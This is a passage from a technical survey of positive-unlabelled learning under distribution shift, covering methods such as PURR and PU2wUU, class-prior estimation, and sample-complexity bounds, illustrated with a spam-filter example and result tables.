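Hammoudeh and Lowd chose settings realistically, using only positive and unlabelled examples for validation. Wang and colleagues found that many PU methods rely on a validation set with labelled negatives, which a PU learner would not have.

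### Ten tabular datasets

In a second set of experiments, the source contained every kind of positive but in different proportions from the target. Hammoudeh and Lowd split the positives in ten standard datasets at the median distance from the average positive. They drew 90 per cent of the source positives from the half nearer the average and 90 per cent of the target positives from the farther half. Each task had 300 labelled positives and 700 unlabelled examples from each population, including validation examples. Each result is again the average error over 100 trials.

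| Dataset | Features | PURR | PU2aPNU | PU2wUU | Weighting | Ordinary PU | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| banana | 2 | 12.9 | 11.8 | 13.3 | 17.4 | 28.8 | 8.6 |
| cod-rna | 8 | 14.7 | 15.1 | 15.5 | 25.2 | 24.9 | 6.5 |
| susy | 18 | 24.2 | 25.6 | 25.8 | 27.3 | 45.9 | 20.5 |
| ijcnn1 | 22 | 22.7 | 17.7 | 24.6 | 23.9 | 34.7 | 6.8 |
| covtype.b | 54 | 29.5 | 32.5 | 29.9 | 39.4 | 55.5 | 22.3 |
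| phishing | 68 | 11.3 | 9.6 | 11.1 | 13.8 | 22.5 | 6.2 |
| a9a | 123 | 27.1 | 26.6 | 27.1 | 32.8 | 32.5 | 20.6 |
| connect4 | 126 | 34.9 | 32.9 | 35.0 | 37.0 | 45.1 | 21.6 |
| w8a | 300 | 17.2 | 21.0 | 16.8 | 29.3 | 41.1 | 6.6 |
| epsilon | 2,000 | 33.5 | 36.5 | 31.5 | 62.8 | 64.6 | 23.7 |

PURR and PU2aPNU beat both baselines on all ten datasets, and PU2wUU did so on all but ijcnn1. The margins over weighting were often smaller than in the image tasks, around three to six points on half the datasets. Smaller margins are expected here because the source covers all the target positives, so weighting can help.

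The design still put weighting at a disadvantage because it split only the positives, which changes the posterior wherever the classes overlap. Sakai and Shimizu had split whole datasets in the same way, which kept the posterior at each input the same.

Even the best of the three new methods was 3 to 11 points worse than the classifier trained on target labels. Someone with a new dataset would also have to choose among the three without seeing test results. Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest PURR for data with few features, PU2aPNU for a moderate number, and PU2wUU for 300 or more. The evidence for this is thin, because PURR was best on only two of the four datasets with fewer than 50 features, with PU2aPNU best on the other two, and only two datasets had 300 or more features.

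### Ranking with one subtraction fewer

Kumagai and colleagues made the same assumption in their 2024 paper on positive distribution shift, but optimized the AUC instead of the error rate. Let f(x, x′) be close to 1 when a model scores x well above x′ and close to 0 when it scores x well below x′. The smoothed AUC on the target is the average of f(x, x′) over x drawn from the target positives and x′ drawn from the negatives.

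The learner has neither sample, but it can replace both. As in the earlier ranking methods, an unlabelled pool can stand in for one class, since this only rescales the average and adds a constant. Here the target pool stands in for the target positives. The negatives x′ come from the source by the usual subtraction. After dropping constants, training minimises

−(average of f, x from u_T and x′ from u_S) + π_S·(average of f, x from u_T and x′ from p_S).

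The first term trains the model to rank this year's mail above last year's. The second keeps it from ranking last year's spam at the bottom merely because that spam was in last year's pool. PURR isolates the target positives with a second subtraction that requires π_T, but this method requires neither the subtraction nor π_T.

The experiments used only 10 labelled positives, with 5,000 unlabelled images from each population. Positives made up 10 per cent of the source. As in the 2020 tests, the labels covered only some kinds of positive. The table compares the method with PURR, which received the true π_T, and with an AUC method that uses no target data.

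| Dataset | Positives in target | Ranking method | PURR | Source data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10% | 0.723 | 0.815 | 0.801 |
| MNIST | 30% | 0.902 | 0.914 | 0.800 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10% | 0.787 | 0.920 | 0.937 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30% | 0.960 | 0.961 | 0.938 |
| SVHN | 10% | 0.554 | 0.511 | 0.518 |
| SVHN | 30% | 0.736 | 0.519 | 0.518 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 0.727 | 0.434 | 0.749 |
| CIFAR-10 | 30% | 0.874 | 0.710 | 0.750 |

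The ranking method clearly beat PURR on SVHN and CIFAR-10, where PURR sometimes did worse than guessing, but PURR had the higher average on the two simpler datasets. Kumagai and colleagues count their method as best or statistically tied for best in 11 of 12 settings, including those with 20 per cent positives. But it had the highest average in only five of the 12, and with eight runs per setting, even a large difference in averages can count as a statistical tie.

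When only 10 per cent of the target pool was positive, the method ranked examples less well than a source-only method, which uses no target data, on three of the four datasets. The method learns about new positives from the difference between the target pool and the negatives, and that difference is small when positives are rare. At 30 per cent, it ranked examples better than the source-only method on all four datasets.

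The comparison did not include PU2wUU or PU2aPNU, which in 2020 had usually beaten PURR on images, so it does not show whether ranking directly is better than the strongest earlier methods.

### Step by step or all at once

In 2026, Kumagai and colleagues published a method for shifts in both classes. It uses two unlabelled sets from each population, with different proportions of positives, such as 70 and 30 per cent. They estimate importance weights for each combination of input and class, and use absolute values to correct impossible estimates, as Hammoudeh and Lowd did.

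With 5,000 source images and 100 to 300 target images, the method reached 82.9 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 when both target classes included kinds of image absent from the source. Training on the target sets alone gave 69.3 per cent, and combining the source and target data without weights gave 82.8, so most of the gain came from having more data. On MNIST, when some source digits had the opposite label, the method reached 72.1 per cent, compared with 69.2 for the combined data without weights and 73.3 for the target sets alone.

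Kumagai and colleagues also tested a two-step version, which first assigns provisional labels and then estimates the weights. The joint version did better on both CIFAR-10 tasks (82.9 against 81.7 per cent, and 71.3 against 69.6), and the two were within 0.7 points of each other on the other five tasks. They suggest that labelling errors carry over into the weights in the two-step version. Hammoudeh and Lowd had the same concern about their own two-step methods, yet these usually beat PURR on images. One possible reason for the different results is that the joint version alternates between updating the weights and the classifier and, unlike PURR, never nests one corrected difference inside another.

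## Estimating the share of positives

Hammoudeh and Lowd's methods need both class priors, π_S and π_T, and their main experiments used the true values. The owner of a real mailbox would have to estimate both, and labelled spam and unlabelled mail alone are not enough to determine even π_S.

Last year's mail consisted of lottery offers, invoices, newsletters and personal mail. In that order, spam followed p_S = (0.9, 0, 0.1, 0) and all mail followed u_S = (0.36, 0.06, 0.22, 0.36). The true share of spam was 40 per cent. The same p_S and u_S are also consistent with a share of 20 per cent, in which case half the lottery offers would have been legitimate and legitimate mail would have followed (0.225, 0.075, 0.25, 0.45). They are even consistent with a share of zero.

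Garg, Wu and colleagues, in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*, write out the general construction. For any γ between 0 and π,

u = (π − γ)·p + (1 − π + γ)·n′, where n′ = (γ·p + (1 − π)·n)/(1 − π + γ).

The 2024 impossibility proof by Liu and colleagues, described earlier, relies on the same reclassification of positives as negatives.

### The largest share that fits

The share can still be too large. If half of last year's mail had been spam, lottery offers would have made up at least 45 per cent of that year's mail, but they made up only 36 per cent. The largest share of p that u can contain is the smallest value of u(x)/p(x). This ratio is 0.36/0.9 = 0.4 for lottery offers and 2.2 for newsletters, so the largest share is 0.4. Mixture proportion estimation usually means estimating this quantity and using it as the class prior.

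Dividing the mixture equation by p(x) shows when that works:

u(x)/p(x) = π + (1 − π)·n(x)/p(x).

The largest share exceeds π by (1 − π) times the smallest value of n(x)/p(x). The largest share therefore equals π if n(x)/p(x) reaches zero or comes arbitrarily close to it. This condition is called irreducibility, and it means that n is not a mixture containing p. Nakajima and Sugiyama (2021), in *Positive-Unlabeled Classification under Class-Prior Shift*, state the same result for regions instead of single inputs, which is the form needed for continuous data.

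Two conditions are stricter than irreducibility but easier to picture. An anchor set is a region where positives occur and negatives never do, such as lottery offers last year. Separability means that the classes do not overlap anywhere, although Mansouri and Ben-David note that some authors use the word for a generalised anchor set. Two bell curves with equal widths and different centres overlap everywhere, so they have no anchor set, but irreducibility holds because n/p approaches zero on the side of the positives away from the negatives. Irreducibility fails if the negatives have the same centre as the positives and are twice as spread out. The minimum of n/p is then one half, so a true prior of 0.4 gives an estimate of 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7.

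### The target share, from the negatives

Last year's spam doesn't help estimate π_T, because the largest share of this year's mail that could have the same distribution as last year's spam is zero. With fixed negatives, the learner can use legitimate mail instead. The ratio u_T(x)/n(x) is lowest for personal mail, at 0.5, so at most half of this year's mail is legitimate. Because personal mail contains no spam, exactly half is legitimate, and π_T = 0.5.

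The learner has no sample of legitimate mail, but Hammoudeh and Lowd show how to make one. The learner estimates the probability that each source email is legitimate, keeps the email with that probability, and discards the rest. Their two-step methods use the same probabilities as weights instead. If the probabilities are right, the kept emails are a fair sample of n. Any standard prior estimator can then estimate 1 − π_T, using the kept emails as the labelled class and this year's mail as the unlabelled pool. This procedure needs no labelled examples of this year's spam.

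In the mailbox example, it works even better than a fair sample of this year's spam. Every kind of spam this year also occurs among legitimate mail, so fitting p_T into u_T gives an estimate of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56.

However, the condition for success is now reversed, so the target positives must not contain the negatives. If target spam were (0, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1), a little of it would look like personal mail, and all mail would follow (0, 0.45, 0.2, 0.35). The smallest ratio would be 0.35/0.6 = 0.58, and the method would return about 0.42 for π_T. This is a lower bound because the method attributes all personal mail to the legitimate class. The filter would still flag only invoices, but its estimated error would be 8 per cent, when the true error is 15 per cent.

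An error in π_S can do far more damage. As shown earlier, guessing 0.2 instead of 0.4 leaves lottery offers in the supposedly legitimate sample. This year's mail contains no lottery offers, so that sample cannot make up any share of it, and the estimate of π_T is 100 per cent. An estimator that averages over broad regions would probably give a less extreme but still unreliable estimate.

### From distributions to samples

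With finite data, the smallest ratio is unreliable because, among many small regions, one will contain few unlabelled examples by chance and pull the estimate down. Garg and colleagues note that any estimator may converge arbitrarily slowly if irreducibility is the only assumption.

One remedy is to reduce each example to a single number. Jain and colleagues proved in 2016 that this preserves the prior if the number is the score of an ideal classifier that separates labelled from unlabelled examples, and that only the ranking of the scores matters. Garg and colleagues' method does not require an ideal classifier. For each threshold, they divide the fraction of held-out unlabelled examples that score above it by the same fraction for held-out labelled positives. A higher threshold usually includes fewer negatives but leaves fewer examples to count, so they choose the threshold that minimizes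 the ratio plus a margin for sampling error.

If half the pool is positive, and 20 per cent of positives and 1 per cent of negatives score above the threshold, the estimate is 0.105/0.2 = 0.525. If some threshold admits positives and no negatives, the estimate converges to the true prior, and its error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size. In the paper's image and text experiments, classifiers tended to isolate a nearly pure group of positives.

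Sometimes no such group exists. *Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence* (Hirose, Narahara and Kanamori, 2026) replaces irreducibility with the assumption that two features are independent within a class. Suppose every spam email has both a link and an attachment, while half of legitimate emails have a link and half have an attachment, independently of each other. If 40 per cent of mail is spam, 55 per cent of all mail has both features, and each of the other three combinations accounts for 15 per cent. Without the independence assumption, the spam share could be as high as 0.55. Removing a spam share of π leaves 0.55 − π with both features. The features are independent in the remaining mail only if this equals 0.15, which gives the correct share, π = 0.4.

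In general the equation is quadratic and can have two solutions, so the learner may need a second pair of feature functions to choose between them. A practical advantage of the assumption is that it can be tested using only the observed samples. Hirose and colleagues give a statistical test for this, and they know of no such test for irreducibility.

### When the labelled positives are biased

If users over-report one kind of spam, u/p is too low for that kind, and the largest share that fits underestimates the prior even when irreducibility holds. *Class Prior Estimation with Biased Positives and Unlabeled Examples* (Jain, Delano and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from biology. Small proteins crystallise more easily than large ones, so they are over-represented in the Protein Data Bank, a collection of protein structures.

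The correction needs three assumptions. The labelled positives and the positives as a whole must consist of the same groups in different proportions, the groups must not overlap, and the negatives must not be a mixture containing any of the groups. Within each group, the labelled positives are then representative of all positives. The algorithm clusters the labelled positives, assigns each unlabelled example to the nearest cluster, estimates the share of positives in each cluster with an ordinary method, and averages these shares, weighted by cluster size.

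Suppose 60 per cent of mail falls in one cluster, where half is spam, and 40 per cent in another, where a quarter is spam. The overall share of spam is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. If 90 per cent of the labels come from the first cluster, which holds only 75 per cent of the spam, an estimator that ignores the bias returns 0.3/0.9, or 0.33.

The last assumption is demanding, because every group of positives needs inputs that negatives rarely or never produce. In this year's mailbox, the filter cannot tell fake invoices from real bills, or spam newsletters from legitimate ones, so each cluster would look entirely like spam and the estimate would be 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. Ignoring the bias would give 0.51 with the reporting rates used earlier (60 per cent for fake invoices and 10 per cent for spam newsletters), because two errors happen to offset each other.

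Jain and colleagues found that the correction improved estimates considerably in practice, even when their assumptions held only partly. But a kind of positive that nobody has labelled forms no cluster, so the method cannot account for new kinds of spam, such as when spammers switch from lottery offers to invoices.

### What a wrong prior costs

As shown earlier, with fixed negatives any guess for π_T below two-thirds gives the best filter, which has an error of 10 per cent. A guess of 0.7 raises the error to 20 per cent. If the guess is above 0.75, the filter flags everything and its error is 50 per cent.

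Unfortunately, only the harmless mistakes can be detected from the data. A guess below 0.5 for the share of spam implies more legitimate personal mail than there is personal mail in total. Every guess from 0.5 to 1 is consistent with some distribution of spam, and assuming irreducibility merely means choosing the lowest.

Hammoudeh and Lowd tested every combination of priors 20 per cent too high or too low on the three tasks with partly unseen positives. The table gives error rates in per cent. π_S is correct in the two middle columns.

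| Task | Method | Both priors right | π_T too low | π_T too high | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | PURR | 9.2 | 12.9 | 13.6 | 25.3 |
| MNIST | PU2aPNU | 7.4 | 6.6 | 10.1 | 18.0 |
| MNIST | PU2wUU | 10.3 | 8.5 | 13.9 | 18.7 |
| Newsgroups | PURR | 13.8 | 15.9 | 15.1 | 18.7 |
| Newsgroups | PU2aPNU | 12.8 | 12.6 | 13.5 | 15.0 |
| Newsgroups | PU2wUU | 14.2 | 13.4 | 16.1 | 17.2 |
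| CIFAR-10 | PURR | 13.7 | 16.0 | 15.3 | 20.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | PU2aPNU | 14.4 | 13.3 | 16.6 | 17.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | PU2wUU | 14.9 | 14.2 | 16.9 | 21.1 |

PURR always did worst when π_S was too high and π_T too low. Its formula contains the factor (1 − π_T)/(1 − π_S), which rises from 1 to 1.5 if both priors are really 0.5 and the learner uses 0.6 for π_S and 0.4 for π_T. The two-step methods did slightly better on all three tasks with π_T too low than with its true value, and worse with π_T too high, which is broadly consistent with the mailbox example. Wrong priors mattered less for newsgroups and photographs, which Hammoudeh and Lowd attribute to the richer features from pretrained networks.

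### The error floor when the prior is unknown

How well can a learner do with no knowledge of the prior and no assumption that identifies it? Mansouri and Ben-David answer this for ordinary PU learning with fair labels. Whatever the learner and however many examples it has, there is some population on which its error is at least

max(π, 1 − π)/min(π, 1 − π)

times the lowest error in its family of classifiers. The only requirement is that the family contain at least two different classifiers.

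The proof needs only one input on which two classifiers in the family disagree. Suppose every example in the population is that input, and that it is positive 20 per cent of the time in one world and 80 per cent in another. The labelled positives and unlabelled examples look the same in both worlds, so the learner gives the same answer in both. If it answers "negative", its error is 80 per cent in the second world, and if it answers "positive", its error is 80 per cent in the first. In either case, that is four times the 20 per cent error that the other answer would have had.

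Knowing the lowest attainable error would not help, because it is 20 per cent in both worlds. In this construction the positives and negatives have identical distributions, which is the most extreme violation of irreducibility. When the family contains a perfect classifier, the bound is zero, so it rules nothing out.

A learner that always assumes a prior of one half comes within sampling error of this floor. With a better guess π̂, the guaranteed factor is the larger of (2π̂ − π)/π and its inverse, if 2π̂ exceeds π. For example, if the true prior π is 0.5, guessing 0.6 gives a factor of 1.4 and guessing 0.4 gives 1.67. Du Plessis and colleagues found that the same quantity, 2π̂ − π, is the effective weight on missed positives.

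Underestimates therefore have the weaker guarantee in ordinary PU learning, whereas in the mailbox with fixed negatives the harm came from overestimates of π_T. The two results agree, because in both cases the more dangerous mistake is to understate the share of the class whose distribution the learner knows. That class is the positives in ordinary PU learning and the negatives when the negatives are fixed. The share of negatives is 1 − π_T, so overestimating π_T understates it.

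### When only the class prior changes

In the simplest kind of shift, both classes keep their distributions and only their shares change. *Prior shift estimation for positive unlabeled data* gives the example of a disease that becomes much more common during an epidemic.

Ranking inputs by their source posterior remains correct, so only the cut-off has to move. The classifier should flag an input when its source posterior exceeds

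π_S(1 − π_T) / (π_S(1 − π_T) + (1 − π_S)π_T).

If the share of positives rises from 20 to 80 per cent, the cut-off falls from 50 to about 6 per cent. *Prior shift estimation* prints the formula for the cut-off with the two priors swapped, which would wrongly raise it to 94 per cent.

Nakajima and Sugiyama fit the ratio p(x)/u_S(x) directly and use the two priors only to set the cut-off. An organisation could therefore delete its training data for privacy reasons and still adapt the classifier later.

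For estimating π_T, the unchanged distributions help a great deal. In that case

u_T − p = [(1 − π_T)/(1 − π_S)]·(u_S − p),

so if π_S is known, the learner needs only the ratio of two differences. If personal mail had fallen from 36 to 18 per cent of all mail and no spam looked like it, the ratio would be one half, and with π_S = 0.4 the new share would be 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. *Prior shift estimation* combines the evidence from all inputs with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two examples are. It proves an error bound that shrinks with the square root of the smallest sample, and that grows if the two classes are similar or if nearly all of the source is positive.

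This estimate does not require irreducibility if π_S is known, but the paper's experiments estimated π_S with a method that does. It does, however, require the positives to stay the same. For the four kinds of email in the original mailbox, where spammers had switched to invoices, it would put π_T at 13 per cent instead of 50.

### Labels taken out of the pool

Data preparation can also change a class prior. In their ICLR 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues call the gap between the pool and the population in the one-sample setting "internal label shift".

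The gap between the share of spam in the leftover mail and the share in new mail widens as more positives get labels. Last year's leftover mail was one-third spam when users had reported a quarter of the spam, but it would be only 14 per cent if they had reported three-quarters. Accordingly, Wang and colleagues found that methods designed for two samples got worse as the number of labelled positives rose, although extra labels ought to help. Estimating the prior from the leftover mail does not solve the problem by itself, because the estimate is correct for that mail but wrong for new mail.

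The correction described earlier for uPU and nnPU, which returns the labelled examples to the pool, also changed the results of other methods. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after the correction. ImageNette is a set of photographs in ten easily distinguished categories, and VPU is a method that trains without a class prior.

| Method | CIFAR-10, first split | CIFAR-10, harder split | ImageNette, first split |
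|---|---|---|---|
| Kato et al. | 81.5 → 86.2 | 75.7 → 79.1 | 72.7 → 76.4 |
| VPU | 84.9 → 86.4 | 77.0 → 77.7 | 56.4 → 77.5 |
| Dist-PU | 81.6 → 87.1 | 73.5 → 72.6 | 70.4 → 72.0 |

On the first CIFAR-10 split, the correction moved Dist-PU from tenth to first among the seventeen methods. Published comparisons that used one-sample data without the correction therefore disadvantaged two-sample methods relative to methods that pick out likely negatives from the pool, which depend less on the pool's exact composition. The correction slightly hurt Dist-PU on the harder split, and no method was best on every dataset.

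The prior π also matters for choosing among trained models. Wang and colleagues prove that models can be compared without labelled negatives by adding 2π times the share of labelled positives they classify as positive to the share of the population they classify as negative. On average this sum equals the accuracy plus π, so it ranks models correctly if π is right. Comparing models by how well they rank labelled positives above unlabelled examples does not require π, but it does not assess the cut-off. On the first CIFAR-10 split, uncorrected VPU models chosen this way had an AUC of 0.929 but an accuracy of only 65.7 per cent, against 84.9 per cent for those chosen with the prior.

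## How many examples recovery takes

Identifiability concerns what can be learned from unlimited data. Someone with a few hundred spam reports also needs to know how quickly the error falls with more examples. Mansouri and Ben-David answer this for several kinds of mismatch. Their learner has labelled positives and unlabelled target data but no unlabelled source data, and they do not assume fixed negatives.

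Their guarantees take the usual form in learning theory. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the samples, the learner's error is at most ε above the lowest error in its family of classifiers. If ε = δ = 0.05, for example, the learner's error is at most five percentage points above that of the best classifier in the family in at least 95 per cent of draws.

The number of examples needed depends on how flexible the family is. The standard measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. Suppose a filter can only flag emails longer than some cut-off. Then d is 1, because the filter can never flag the shorter of two emails without the longer. If it can flag either the emails longer than a cut-off or the emails shorter than one, d is 2, because it can flag either of two emails alone but cannot flag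 only the middle one of three.

The number of examples needed also depends on whether the family contains a perfect classifier. If it does, the task is called realizable. The general case, which doesn't assume this, is called agnostic. The mailbox falls under the agnostic case because even the best filter has an error of 10 per cent.

With fair labels, a realizable task takes about d/ε labelled positives and at most about d/ε unlabelled examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. The agnostic case takes about d/ε² of each, provided the learner knows the class prior (without it, the error floor described earlier applies). Halving ε doubles the number of examples in a realizable task and quadruples it in an agnostic one. The agnostic case takes more because the learner has to compare error rates that may differ by only ε, whereas in a realizable task a single labelled positive rules out every classifier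 that rejects it. Mansouri and Ben-David prove that the agnostic figures are nearly the best possible, and that no number of examples of one kind makes up for too few of the other.

### The classifier that accepts the fewest

For realizable tasks, Mansouri and Ben-David use a learner that Bing Liu and co-workers proposed in 2002 for sorting text documents. It considers only the classifiers that accept every labelled positive and picks the one that accepts the fewest unlabelled examples. It does not need the class prior.

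Suppose we rank this year's emails by length from 0 (shortest) to 100 (longest), and the longest 40 per cent are spam. The filter may flag everything above a cut-off or everything below one. If the reported spam runs from rank 62 to rank 99, then "62 and above" and "99 and below" both flag all of it. The learner picks the first because it flags only 38 per cent of this year's mail, while the second flags 99 per cent. The chosen filter misses the spam between ranks 60 and 62, so its error is 2 per cent.

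The labels limit how many positives the chosen classifier can miss. A large enough sample of fair labels will probably include at least one example from every region where two classifiers in the family disagree and that contains at least a share ε of the positives. A classifier that missed more than ε of the positives would then reject a labelled example, so the learner would have ruled it out.

The unlabelled pool then limits the false alarms. The perfect classifier also accepts every labelled positive, so the learner's choice accepts no more of the pool than the perfect one. It therefore has no more false alarms than missed positives, and it misses few positives. After allowing for sampling error, the proof bounds the total error by 14ε.

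Some families can be learned from positives alone, but many cannot. If the inputs lie on a circle, a straight line can cut off any one of them and keep the rest. When an input is missing from the labelled positives, a learner cannot tell from them whether that input is negative or has not come up yet. For families like this, Mansouri and Ben-David prove that the number of unlabelled examples must grow at least in proportion to 1/ε.

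### When some positives are under-reported

Under SAR labelling, some kinds of positive are rarer among the labels than in the target. The weight ratio r measures the worst case. It is the smallest ratio of a region's share of the labelled positives to its share of the target positives, taken over the regions where two classifiers in the family disagree. (This r is a single number, unlike the posterior r(x) used earlier.) For example, if users under-report spam from certain senders, a filter that sees only length is unaffected as long as each range of lengths has the same share of the labelled spam as of the target spam.

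In the earlier example with uneven reporting, newsletters were 10 per cent of the spam but 1.8 per cent of the reports, so r is 0.18 for a filter that can treat newsletters separately. This equals the lowest propensity score divided by the average, 0.1/0.55.

Mansouri and Ben-David prove that the same learner still works, but the number of labelled positives it needs grows from about d/ε to about d/(rε). The number of unlabelled examples it needs does not change. A region containing a fraction ε of the target positives contains at least a fraction rε of the labelled positives, so the learner only needs enough labels to sample regions that small. At r = 0.18, it needs about 5.5 times as many labels as with fair reporting.

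This is nearly the best any learner can do. The lower bound comes from a set of rare inputs, any of which may be positive or negative. The unlabelled data look the same whichever inputs are positive, so a learner can only tell from the labels. The biased labelling makes each informative label rarer by a factor of 1/r.

The learner does not need the propensity scores either. Propensity weighting uses labels to count how many positives each kind contains, but this learner needs only some labels of each kind, because the theorem assumes that the input determines the class. That assumption fails in the mailbox, where some newsletters are spam and others are legitimate. A few reports of spam newsletters would make the learner flag all newsletters, and its error would be 20 per cent instead of 10.

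### Labels for positives that no longer occur

Positive covariate shift also allows labelled positives of a kind that never occurs in the target. In the length example, suppose last year's reports included one-line spam, shorter than any email this year. The filter "62 and above" rejects some of the reported spam, so the learner has to choose "99 and below", which accepts all of it. The learner's error rises from 2 to 61 per cent.

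A minimum weight ratio does not prevent this, because it limits how much the labels may under-represent the target positives but not how many irrelevant positives they may contain. Mansouri and Ben-David adapt a construction from Ben-David and Urner to show that other learners can fail too.

A third of all inputs form a core that is always positive. A hidden set J contains half of the remaining inputs. Half of the labelled positives come from the core and half from J. Half of the target also comes from the core. In one world, the other half of the target comes from J and is positive. In the other world, it comes from the inputs outside both J and the core, and is negative. The family contains only two classifiers, "accept everything" and "accept only the core", so its VC dimension is 1. Each classifier is perfect in one of the worlds, and r is never below one half.

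To tell the worlds apart, a learner would have to notice whether any input outside the core appears in both samples. This is like looking for a shared birthday between two groups of people. If the number of possible inputs, |X|, is large, small samples will probably contain no match in either world. Mansouri and Ben-David prove that a learner can fail if its labelled and unlabelled examples together number fewer than

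√(2(1 − 2(2ε + δ))·|X|/3) − 2.

The original result is about a learner with source labels for both classes. *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, 2012) states that this learner can fail if it has fewer than √((1 − 2(ε + δ))·|X|) examples. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) concludes that the VC dimension alone cannot bound the number of examples needed.

#### Growth with the number of features

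Similar real inputs tend to share a class. A Lipschitz constant λ makes this precise by requiring inputs of opposite classes to be at least 1/λ apart. The construction still works under this requirement. If each input has k features between 0 and 1, a grid with spacing 1/λ has (1 + λ)^k points, and any labelling of the grid meets the requirement. Putting the construction on this grid replaces |X| with (1 + λ)^k.

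With λ = 1, opposite classes must be a full unit apart, which is the whole range of a feature. The grid is then the 2^k corners of a cube. With ε = δ = 0.05, the bound is √(0.467 × 2^k) − 2, so about 700 examples are too few in 20 dimensions and about 716,000 are too few in 40. Every two extra features roughly double the bound.

These figures apply to the worst case, in which J is scattered over the corners without any pattern. The bound also depends on the family being small. If the family contained a classifier that accepted only the core and J, that classifier would be perfect in both worlds, and the learner that accepts the fewest would find it. But J is unknown, so the family would need such a classifier for every possible J, which would give it a very large VC dimension.

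In general, old labels do no harm if some classifier in the family accepts them all and is also perfect on the target. The proof for SAR then applies unchanged. For example, a filter that can decide on lottery offers separately can flag them without adding errors, because none arrive this year. Ben-David draws a similar distinction for learners with labels of both classes. Such a learner needs no target data if the family fits the source perfectly and the weight ratio is above zero at every input, but it may need a very large amount if the family is known to fit only the target.

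### Discarding old labels box by box

Mansouri and Ben-David also give an algorithm for positive covariate shift, again adapted from Ben-David and Urner. It divides the input space into small boxes and discards every labelled positive whose box contains no unlabelled target example. It then runs the same learner on the remaining labels. In the length example, no email this year falls in the range of the one-line spam, so the algorithm discards those reports and returns to the rule "62 and above".

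The guarantee requires a margin γ, meaning that any ball of radius γ in which target inputs can occur must lie entirely in one class, both in reality and according to the perfect classifier. The boxes have sides of γ/√k, so their diagonal is γ. A box that contains a target example therefore lies entirely in one class, and the perfect classifier assigns it to that class. If the box also contains a labelled positive, that class must be positive, so keeping the label cannot rule out the perfect classifier. The guarantee would cover the length example only if there were a gap between the longest legitimate email and the shortest spam.

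The table shows how the numbers of examples grow, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. These are all upper bounds.

| Setting | Labelled positives | Unlabelled target examples |
|---|---|---|
| Realizable, fair labels | d/ε | d/ε |
| Realizable, SAR | d/(rε) | d/ε |
| Realizable, positive covariate shift with a margin | d/(r²ε) | (√k/γ)^k/(π_T·ε) + d/ε |
| Agnostic, fair labels, known class prior | d/ε² | d/ε² |

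The second factor of 1/r in the third row arises because many of the labels may lie in boxes with few or no target positives. With r = 0.18, the learner needs about 30 times as many labels as it would with fair labels, whereas under SAR it needs 5.5 times as many. The exponential term arises because there are (√k/γ)^k boxes, and the learner needs an example from every box that holds a noticeable share of the target positives. This term appears only in the unlabelled column, and unlabelled data are usually cheap to collect.

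With two features and a margin of 0.1, there are about 200 boxes. For π_T = 0.5 and ε = δ = 0.05, the constants in the proof imply that the learner would need about 2.3 million unlabelled examples. These constants are not optimised, so far fewer examples would probably do in practice. With 20 features and a margin of 0.5, which corresponds to λ = 1, there are about 10¹⁹ boxes. The lower bound for that case is only about 700 examples, so the true requirement could be almost anywhere between that and the upper bound from the proof.

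The margin condition is also hard to meet. Ben-David calls it "unrealistically optimistic" to assume that natural data fall into well-separated clusters with one class each. He prefers a weaker condition, under which the boundary between the classes only has to pass through regions where inputs are rare. A learner with source labels for both classes can then give each target example the label of its nearest source example. But part of that method's error bound shrinks only as m^(−1/(k+1)), where m is the number of source examples and k is the number of features. With 20 features, halving that part takes about two million times as many examples.

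None of this helps with the original mailbox, even with a margin, because last year's labels include no invoices, so r is zero for any filter that can treat invoices separately.

### A bound for any shift

For arbitrary positive shift, Mansouri and Ben-David drop the weight ratio and return to the agnostic case. Their learner minimises the share of unlabelled examples it accepts plus 2π_T times the share of labelled positives it rejects. This is the 2014 PU risk without its constant, computed from whatever labels are available. If the learner knows π_T and has about d/ε² examples of each kind, its error is at most

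lowest error in the family + 2(1 + 2π_T)·ε + 4π_T·(λ_P + D).

λ_P is the lowest combined rate at which a single classifier in the family misses labelled and target positives. It is zero if the family includes a classifier that accepts everything. Any two classifiers in the family disagree on some share of the labelled positives and some share of the target positives. The distance D is twice the largest difference between these two shares, so it lies between 0 and 2.

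In the uneven-reporting example, invoices were 98.2 per cent of the reports and 90 per cent of the spam, so D is about 0.16 for a filter that can treat each kind of email separately. With π_T = 0.5 and unlimited data, the bound is 10 + 33 = 43 per cent. The learner flags only invoices and has an error of 10 per cent, so the bound is valid but loose.

In the original mailbox, invoices were 90 per cent of this year's spam but absent from last year's, so D is 1.8. The distance term alone is then 360 per cent, which makes the bound useless because no error rate can exceed 100 per cent. At π_T = 0.5, the distance term reaches 100 per cent once the shares differ by 25 percentage points in some relevant region. Ben-David states the underlying inequality without doubling the difference. Using that version would halve the distance terms to about 16 and 180 per cent, but the second would still exceed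 100 per cent. When the labelled and target positives are disjoint and the family can tell them apart, a bound of this type can never help, because it uses labelled positives as imperfect substitutes for target positives.

### Fair labels and the wrong unlabelled data

The mismatch can also lie in the unlabelled data. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis, 2025) assumes a realizable task in which the labelled examples are a fair sample of the target positives, but the unlabelled pool comes from a different population. One of its examples is finding genes that cause disease. The confirmed genes come from specialised studies, while the unlabelled pool may contain every known gene, including many irrelevant ones.

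They require the pool to cover the target. For any region A, with u the distribution of the pool,

u_T(A) ≤ u(A)^(1/q)/σ,

where q is at least 1 and σ lies between 0 and 1. If half the pool is target data and half is anything else, this holds with q = 1 and σ = 0.5, because no region can be more than twice as common in the target as in the pool. A larger q allows more extreme gaps in rare regions. With q = 2 and σ = 1, a region with 1 per cent of the pool may contain up to 10 per cent of the target.

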